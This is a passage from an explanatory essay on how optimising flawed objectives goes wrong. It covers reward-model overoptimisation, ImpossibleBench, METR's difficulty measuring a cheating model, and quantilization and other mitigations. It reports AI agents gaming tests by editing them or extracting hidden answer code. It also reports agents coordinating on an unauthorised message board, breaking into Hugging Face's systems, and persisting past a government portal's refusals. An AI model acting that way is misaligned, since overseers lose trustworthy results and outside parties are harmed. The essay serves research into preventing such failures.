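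Marklund and colleagues use true values that run from −1 to 1, and they compare two baselines. The first is the best that a system can do if it knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. For instance, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the result when a system that knows its surroundings perfectly maximises an arbitrary objective unrelated to anyone's wishes. They expect this to be far worse, with a value close to zero, because the system would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic.

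In one hypothetical case, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. It scores better when there are fewer power cuts and when its code passes simulation tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never have got a code change accepted.

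In a toy case, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. One outcome in a hundred is safe, and one in a million is attainable. Suppose all the outcomes are dealt at random into a million lists, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The system discovers which list it is and brings about the outcome that the objective ranks highest on it. The designer doesn't know which list that will be, so the objective needs to rank a safe outcome first on a large share of them. An arbitrary objective does this on 1% of the lists. To do it on 50%, the objective must contain at least 2.33 bits of information about people's wishes for each list, or 2.33 million bits in total.

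Theorem 1 gives the general form. The number of bits is at least

(1/a) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

Here T is the safety threshold. The baseline B is the average value from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation (in the toy case, the average alone is enough). The attainability a is the probability that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. With T = 0.5, B = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, the bracket comes to 2.33, which gives the toy case's 2.33 million bits.

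That is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on such judgements would need at least 2.3 million of them. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. It would not guarantee safety, because the theorem gives only a minimum, and an objective can contain more information than that and still be unsafe.

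The amount becomes prohibitive only under more extreme assumptions. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound only to about 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes. Attainability has a much larger effect, and at one in a trillion the original example would need about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues assume large values for both factors. In their coding example, an outcome is the whole future history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would need to cover millions or billions of alternatives in case the first choices proved unattainable. For the bracket to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe histories may well be extremely rare among all possible histories, since almost any terabyte of random data describes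 nothing like a working grid, but a designer would not normally have to specify them one at a time.

Theorem 1 assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout that began an hour later. But people tend to value similar outcomes similarly, and developers train reward models so that a judgement about one case will carry over to similar ones. Even an instruction as short as "keep the power on" covers a vast number of histories.

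Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and partly address it in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into kinds, where outcomes of the same kind have the same value and different kinds remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the probability that a capable system could bring about at least one outcome of a given kind. If outcomes of the same kind are either all attainable or all unattainable, sorting them doesn't change a, and the bound is as high as before. Marklund and colleagues consider it natural to expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable.

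The bound depends heavily on this step. Suppose that each kind contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one outcome of a given kind is attainable is then 63%. If the system can reliably bring about whatever is attainable, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to less than four. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, but the theorem does not determine where. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. They have shown that a fixed objective can require an impractical amount of information, but not that objectives for real systems do.

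### A little pressure helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law. However small the amount of information about people's wishes, some objective containing no more than that amount can improve on the uninformed baseline if the system optimises it gently enough. Optimisation pressure here is the weight the system gives to its score relative to how far it departs from its starting behaviour. The main condition is that the policies the system could start with sometimes differ in true value even though they look equally good.

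The proof uses an objective made of a faint copy of the true value and a lot of random noise. At zero pressure, the system chooses among the starting policies at random. As the pressure rises from zero, the true value initially increases at a rate equal to the strength of the copy multiplied by the average variance in true value among those policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure always helps. Likewise, in the first table, a search over a thousand plans does much better than a random pick.

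The theorem does not establish how much optimisation pressure is too much, or guarantee that a particular objective will have a useful range. In the first table, where one plan in 100,000 is a freak, the best search size is about 1,600 plans. If one in a million were a freak, the best size would be about 14,000. The agency would have to know how common freak plans were to know when to stop searching. Maier and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers should limit the optimisation of general-purpose AI on principle.

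People who cannot locate the point in advance may still be able to detect it as the search widens. With random checks, the agency would have to examine about 300,000 plans for a 95% chance of finding a single freak. Checking the winners is much more efficient, because a freak plan wins any search that includes it. If the agency widened its search in stages and had someone examine each winner before acting on it, it could stop at the first bad one. This works only if the examiner can recognise a plan worth −10 by reading it. Neth warns that if people have to wait for the results instead, the harm may appear late and unrelated events may hide its cause.

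## What have experiments and real incidents shown?

Experimenters can plot how the winner's true value changes as the search widens, because they choose tasks where they can determine how good each answer is without relying on the score. They widen the search in steps and record the winner's score and true value at each step. The agency cannot do this because it has no easy way to measure true value.

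### How far the winner is from an ordinary answer

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest kind of search to study. Experimenters compare values of N by the divergence from the base distribution, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula has a short derivation. Rank every answer that the model might give by its score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower. For an answer picked at random, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a u below x only if all N answers do, which has probability x^N, so the density of the winner's u is N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over all winners:

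ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u for winners is −1/N, which gives the formula. With 64 answers, the divergence is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. OpenAI compares this with always answering from the top 1/64 of the distribution, which has a divergence of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. The best of 64 random answers falls outside that top 1/64 a little over a third of the time, so it stays closer to ordinary behaviour.

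The derivation assumes nothing about the score except that no two answers tie. The divergence therefore measures how strongly a search selects among answers, and random scores would give the same 3.17 nats.

An experimenter can use one large pool of answers to plot how the true value of the chosen answer changes with N, the number of answers searched. For each N, they take every possible subset of N answers, pick the best-scoring answer in each, and average the true values of those picks.

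### A model in place of the public

The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

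At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Then it fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Unselected answers have an average gold score of zero. The constant α describes how much the proxy helps at the start, and β describes how quickly that help wears off.

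The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because d is the square root of the divergence, the divergence at zero is four times that at the peak. If a proxy's curve peaked at 64 answers (3.17 nats), choosing from about 890,000 answers (12.7 nats) would do no better on average than taking the model's first answer. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

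These are extrapolations, but the best-of-N formula, which Gao and colleagues chose using data for up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results well when they ran searches of up to 60,000. Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

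Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it than best-of-N sampling to produce either the gains or the losses. Reinforcement learning to 10 nats and choosing the best of 60,000 answers therefore have the same divergence, but may do very different amounts of harm.

If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of true value, the gold score would have kept rising. Because it fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had some other distribution, or that some other Goodhart effect was at work.

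The same rise and fall appears in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. A parabola in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. It is also unclear how much wider a search can get before quality falls if people collect more judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

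### Four possible curves

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true value can change as N grows. It can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the third pattern reward hacking, a term that more generally means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. The hacking threshold is the N at which true value peaks in that pattern.

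Picking the highest-scoring answer can become less reliable after only a few candidates. Suppose a model's answers are wrong if they score in the bottom half or the top 5%, and right otherwise. One random answer is right 45% of the time. The highest-scoring of four is right 75% of the time, which is the peak, and the highest-scoring of a hundred is right less than 1% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve never turns more than once for any bounded true values. That seems too broad. If the top-scoring one in 10,000 answers in the example are right after all, the winner is still right about 75% of the time with four answers and less than 2% of the time with a hundred, but it is almost always right with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds only if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that assumption, an engineer who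 sees results improve or worsen as N grows cannot rule out a later reversal.

Khalaf and colleagues used an established reward model as the gold standard and trained small proxies to predict its preferences. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Some runs showed the rise and fall, but an engineer could not have located the peak without the gold scores.

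### Answers that are simply right or wrong

A gold model is also a model, so it may miss the same errors as the proxy. School mathematics avoids this problem because each question has a correct answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. An openly available reward model chose among up to 512 attempts at each question.

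On GSM8K, 79.3% of the chosen answers were correct at the best search size, but 71.5% were correct at 512 attempts. Accuracy also fell on MATH-500, a harder set, from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 17.3% to 1.7%. A scoring rule that marked down unfamiliar answers kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 attempts.

A search over 512 answers has a divergence of 5.2 nats, about half of what OpenAI's summarisation training could typically reach before quality fell, although the two methods are not directly comparable. A search size that is safe for one proxy and task is a poor guide to what is safe for another. On BBH-Hard, almost all the answers the reward model chose in a larger search were wrong, and it chose only a tenth as many right answers as it had in a smaller search.

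### Robots choosing among 75 movements

A robot that makes a bad choice can hit someone's hand. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the robot's model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A verifier (a second simulation) predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for task progress and safety. The robot carried out the first five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, then chose again.

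Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. In some runs they added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In others they made the predicted arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. They did not change the world in which the robot acted. They counted a run as a safe completion only if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety constraint.

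| Tasks and verifier | Proposals per decision | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people, predicted arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, predicted arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
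| Handing over a soda, errors in position | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, predicted arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

More search kept helping when the verifier was perfect. When the verifier was faulty, more search still helped slightly over all cases, but most of the safety gain disappeared. Khattar and colleagues picked the cases in the last four rows because the effect was strong there, and the samples are small. Safe completions by the robots near people fell from 41 in 50 runs to 35, which could be chance. The soda result rests on ten runs at each search size. In the obstacle tasks, performance partly recovered at 75 proposals.

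The individual decisions provide stronger evidence. A robot can choose an unsafe movement because the verifier gives progress more weight than the danger it predicts. This fault lies in the weights and can occur even when the predictions are perfect. The robot can also choose an unsafe movement because the verifier wrongly predicts that it is safe. To isolate these wrong predictions, Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to decisions from the runs with errors in position. The rule discarded every movement that the verifier expected to be unsafe and took the most productive of the rest. It chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five proposals per decision, and 161 times with 75 proposals for the same decisions.

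The optimizer's curse applies to safety. Each extra proposal is another chance for the verifier to overlook a danger, and a movement that cuts a corner can make more progress than one that goes around. No filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions can remove dangerous movements that the verifier has overlooked.

Wider searches also kept helping in some language tasks. With OpenAI's WebGPT, choosing the best of four answers already made people significantly more likely to prefer the result, and choosing the best of 64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning. The point at which a wider search starts to do harm therefore differs greatly from task to task.

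### Coding agents with no honest way to pass

In the experiments so far, the system only chose from a list, but an agent can also change the conditions of the test. An agent that breaks a rule may be pursuing its score at the expense of what people want, or it may have misread an instruction. Poor containment is a separate problem because it lets an agent reach things it should not, whatever its reason for trying.

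*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests whether an agent will pursue its score instead of following the specification. The researchers altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might imply that a function should return 2, while the altered test expects 3. A program that follows the specification must fail, so any pass shows that the agent departed from it. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to edit the tests.

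GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files, but only 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction, while others wrote programs that detected the test and returned the expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in the comparison cheated less than an older one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

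On another set of short problems, where each altered test file contradicted both itself and the specification, GPT-5's cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It cheated on as many as 92% of the tasks with the loosest wordings and on 1% with the strictest. One of the loose wordings told the agent to follow the specification and to "pass all tests", but it could not do both. Cheating under that instruction is weak evidence of proxy pursuit, because the agent had to disobey half of the instruction either way. However, GPT-5 still cheated on over 85% of the tasks when the instruction did not mention passing.

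Strict wording helped much less with the real software projects, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% when the tests contradicted themselves. Misread instructions are unlikely to explain the remaining 54%, since the agents had been told plainly to stop.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of attempts. Letting an agent submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the ordinary tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the impossible ones.

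### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered the same behaviour in June 2026 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

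METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

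| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend, METR believed that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research work.

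Some of this cheating is clearly proxy pursuit, because the model used methods that the task had ruled out. Exploiting a bug that no instruction mentions is a less clear case, and METR acknowledges that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the cheating rate. Both kinds do similar damage to anyone who relies on the result. Test scores are a proxy for ability, and the model's efforts to score well made them almost useless to the people who had set the test.

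### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that served as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across several models and intended them to work in isolation and without internet access.

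Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

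Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had accidentally reproduced the conditions of ImpossibleBench on a large scale, with agents that could do much more than edit a test.

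Accounts of the motive have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also gives cheating by looking up solutions as a primary motive. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to over a thousand transcripts, judge that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the correct flag without doing the task. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and hoped data from other test runs would show them how to get past that check.

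They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack did not improve the score.

This is strong evidence of proxy pursuit, because the agents put their effort into what a scorer would accept instead of into the tasks. But it doesn't fit the simple picture of a machine that picks the plan with the highest score. The agents acted on a false belief about their objective, and the result was bad even by the score that OpenAI actually used. Some also took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute much of this recruitment to a belief that the group's research would be useful and to a general inclination to help other agents.

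OpenAI says training may have contributed to the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the main model involved, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training rewarded some of this. OpenAI also reports that the incident came mainly from agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and that some turned to riskier strategies as their effort increased. This resembles the curves from the controlled tests, but OpenAI did not set out to vary effort while holding everything else fixed.

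Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task, so misread instructions explain little of this behaviour.

Cheating on a test became an attack on another company because the models were poorly contained. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards. An internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. If the isolation had held, agents might still have tried to fool the scorer, but the main damage would have been to OpenAI's test results. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

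The number of agents probably mattered as well. A barrier that stops nearly every agent is little use against tens of thousands if one agent's success can spread to the rest. A rare success, like one of the agency's freak plans, matters mainly when the numbers are large. These agents also shared what they found, which separate samples in a best-of-N search cannot do.

### The Medicare portal

A less well-documented case came to light in September 2026. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medical care. OpenAI said that its models had "attempted to look up answers" and had taken actions it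 did not intend. The company found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

The Polish technology site Geekweek, in *Jest pierwszy znany przypadek ataku AI na instytucję rządową*, adds that this happened during an internal test of the models' abilities. The portal at first refused the agent's requests, but the agent kept trying until it got access. OpenAI says the data its models reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The Australian government says the agent also saved files on an internal server. OpenAI noticed the activity in August, during a wider review of its models' behaviour, and notified Australia on 10 September. Australia has opened an investigation, which will also examine why its systems did not detect the breach.

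Containment clearly failed in the Medicare case, since neither the portal nor OpenAI stopped the agent, and neither noticed for weeks. The evidence that the agent was pursuing a proxy is much weaker than in the Hugging Face case. A score for correct answers would ignore how the agent obtained them, so a wide search for answers could lead it to work around a refusal. But the agent could also have persisted because it mistook the refusal for a technical fault, or because its instructions did not say which sources were off limits. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could compare these explanations by reading what the agents wrote as they worked. The public facts about the Medicare case do not settle which explanation is right.

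## Can the search be restrained so that a wrong objective does less harm?

In the example with freak plans, the agency can choose the best search size only if it knows how common those plans are. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage without that knowledge. Most keep the flawed score but give it less influence over the choice.

### Drawing from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule called quantilization in a paper presented in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer chooses a base distribution, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely a person is to choose them. The system ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random. When q = 1, it behaves like the base distribution, and as q shrinks, it comes closer to always choosing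 the highest-scoring plan.

Suppose the agency scores a million schedules and draws one from the top 10,000, so q is 0.01. If one schedule in 100,000 is harmful, the million contains about ten harmful ones. At worst, all ten are in the top 10,000, and the chance of drawing one is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. In general,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The bound holds because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Carey (2019) gives a short proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The agency does not need to know which schedules are harmful or what is wrong with its objective. According to MIRI, quantilization is also the optimal strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

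Best-of-N sampling has a matching bound. If a share h of plans is harmful, the chance that N random plans include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − h)^N ≤ N × h

and the system cannot choose a harmful plan that it never generated. The bound also covers harms of different sizes. The density of the winner's rank, N u^(N−1), is never more than N, so no plan becomes more than N times as likely. The best of 100 plans therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. For the best of a million, with one harmful plan in 100,000, the bound on the probability of harm is ten, which is useless. A quantilizer can score a million plans and keep its bound at 1 in 1,000, because the bound depends on q and not on the number of plans scored.

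### Where the bound stops helping

Both bounds multiply the risk already in the base distribution, so the choice of that distribution matters a great deal. If one ordinary schedule in 50 is harmful, a q of 0.01 gives a bound of two, which means every schedule the system draws could be harmful. A program that combines letters and holds at random might propose holding every payment in a city far more often than a caseworker would.

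Small risks also add up. If each monthly schedule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful schedule in ten years is about 11%. A system that made a thousand decisions a day at the same risk could cause harm about once a day.

The problem is worse if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which a person would take one time in a hundred. A person would take all three about once in a million attempts. If those steps score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

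Carey splits a plan's true value into its score and an unscored part, and the guarantee depends on a less obvious assumption, that the unscored part is not too bad on average under the base distribution. *When to quantilization* justifies this by saying that teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The bound works if the unscored part can only lower a plan's value. If it can also raise the value, benefits in ordinary plans can hide harm in the high-scoring ones. Suppose 99% of schedules have an unscored benefit of 1, and the top-scoring 1% have an unscored harm of 99. The average is zero, so ordinary practice looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks a schedule with the harm of 99. Carey shows that when the unscored part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps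 a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, beat the maximising system on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did substantially better on the hopping task at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a trained network only approximates one. An author replying to a reader in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

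### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. This is less cautious than it sounds, because a freak plan that scores 20 passes any threshold that an ordinary plan can pass. If the system draws plans at random until one passes, the risk depends on how many ordinary plans pass too. With the threshold at 3.3, about 1% of plans pass, and the satisficer is practically a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With the threshold at 6, only about one ordinary plan in 90,000 passes, and almost half of the accepted plans are freaks. A threshold of 6 can still seem moderate, because the best of a million ordinary plans scores about 6.9.

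The rule also doesn't specify how to find an acceptable plan. A system that always picks the top-scoring plan satisfies it, and so does one that builds a second system to maximise the score. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid building such a second system if people would hardly ever do so, because that plan would then have a very low probability in the base distribution.

### Charging for departures from normal behaviour

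Developers who train language models by reward often keep the model close to its earlier behaviour with a penalty. The system maximises

average score − λ × (divergence from the base distribution)

where λ is the price of one nat of divergence. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(score/λ)

With λ = 1, each extra point of score makes a plan about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. A very high λ leaves the base distribution almost unchanged, and a very low one makes the system nearly always choose the highest-scoring plan. Goldilocks' law, the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, concerns a penalty of this form.

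The exponential also magnifies mistakes in the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward as a mixture of real acceptability and a spurious feature. If the spurious feature, perhaps a confident tone, makes up a fifth of the reward and λ is 0.1, then an answer that scores one point higher on it becomes exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely relative to an equally acceptable answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reward seems predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the true rate of acceptable answers.

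The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which one plan in 100,000 scores 20 but is worth −10. The penalty uses the value of λ that works best in that example, about 3.2.

| Rule | Chance of a freak plan | Expected value | Expected value if there were no freak plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of a million | over 99.9% | −10.0 | 3.4 |
| Best of 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
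| Satisficer, threshold 6 | 48% | −3.1 | 3.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 3.2 | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The penalty does badly because a plan's probability keeps growing with its score. To keep a plan that scores 20 unlikely, λ has to be so high that the system hardly favours good ordinary plans. A quantilizer ignores differences in score within the top 1%, so a score of 20 raises a plan's chance of being chosen no more than a score of 4 does. The difference between the two methods would be smaller if scores had an upper limit.

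### Softer choices, and knowing when to stop

Sampling exactly from the penalised distribution is impractical for a language model, because it requires a sum over every possible continuation. Soft best-of-N is a workable substitute. The system generates N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, in which the system takes the top scorer from a random number of candidates. This method has only one setting to choose, and if scores are evenly spread, its result is within 0.007 nats of the penalised distribution.

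Someone still has to choose the setting. Khalaf and colleagues offer HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the hacking threshold, the point at which true value peaks. It needs a set of answers with both their proxy scores and their true scores. The agency could get these only by following up what happened to claimants under many schedules. Even if it did this for a thousand schedules, they would almost certainly include no freak plan. The estimated true value would then keep rising as the search widened, and the agency would conclude that it was safe to search a million plans.

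In their robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues compared soft selection with choosing the highest-scoring of 75 proposed movements. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%.

| Fault in the verifier | Safe completion, top scorer → soft | Runs with a violation, top scorer → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
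| Predicted arm too responsive | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Errors in position | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These gains are modest and may be overstated. Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β, none of which was best for every fault. Each row uses a value that did well for that fault, so the optimizer's curse applies to the comparison itself.

They also tried changing the weights on the verifier's safety and progress scores. For the hardest tasks near people, when the predicted arm was too responsive, soft selection safely completed 43 of 50 runs with the new weights, compared with 34 with the old ones. Across all 57 test cases with that fault, however, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the predicted arm was too weak, the new weights reduced both safety and completion.

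### Marking down the unfamiliar

Pessimistic scoring keeps the rule of taking the top scorer but changes the score:

cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

Like shrinkage, this marks down plans whose scores are unreliable. The difficulty is measuring uncertainty for a single plan. Yu and colleagues train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal response to them. The network predicts familiar answers well and strange ones badly, so they use its error to measure uncertainty. They argue that penalties on the whole distribution are too conservative because they treat all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

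The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 attempts.

| Questions | Reward model alone | With the uncertainty penalty | Most familiar answer, ignoring the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than any use of the reward model at this search size. On BBH-Hard, the penalty slowed the decline in accuracy, which still fell from 18.5% at the best search size to 11.0%.

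Pessimism helps when the score is wrong about unfamiliar plans, but not when it is wrong about familiar ones, where the model's uncertainty is low. The agency's original model counted every unclaimed payment as recovered. Its data included thousands of unclaimed payments, so an uncertainty penalty would have left those schedules at the top.

### Aiming at the evaluator's verdict

Some alignment researchers think that adjusting the score misses the main problem. They object to any design in which one part of a system proposes plans solely to score well with a second part that evaluates them. This gives the proposer an incentive to find plans that mislead the evaluator. If the set of possible plans is rich enough, some will mislead the evaluator however carefully it is built, and improving it only changes which plans do so.

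Suppose the agency replaced its forecasting model with a panel of experienced caseworkers and told the system to maximise the panel's approval. A capable enough system might find that the panel approves of schedules with long, reassuring explanations, or overlooks harm that appears only in an appendix. A system that aimed to pay the right people would have no reason to search for such weaknesses. These researchers accept that developers may use an evaluator during training, but they object to a finished system whose goal is the evaluator's approval.

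Some argue that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, so evaluators could stay ahead of proposers if both improved together. This is plausible when someone wrote the plan in good faith, but much less so when the proposer knows how the check works and designs plans to pass it. Others would keep the evaluator and restrain the proposer, for example by quantilizing, but that requires a base distribution whose high-scoring plans are mostly good.

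The objection is also stronger when the search is wider. A person who compares three plans for next month may pick an overrated one, but is unlikely to come across one that exploits a flaw in their judgement. The objection applies fully only to systems that search an enormous range of plans for the highest score.

Nobody has a reliable way to give a system the underlying aim instead of the evaluator's verdict. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that training by reward can itself produce systems that pursue the verdict. This supports the worry about evaluators but doesn't show how to avoid the problem.

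### Approving each step

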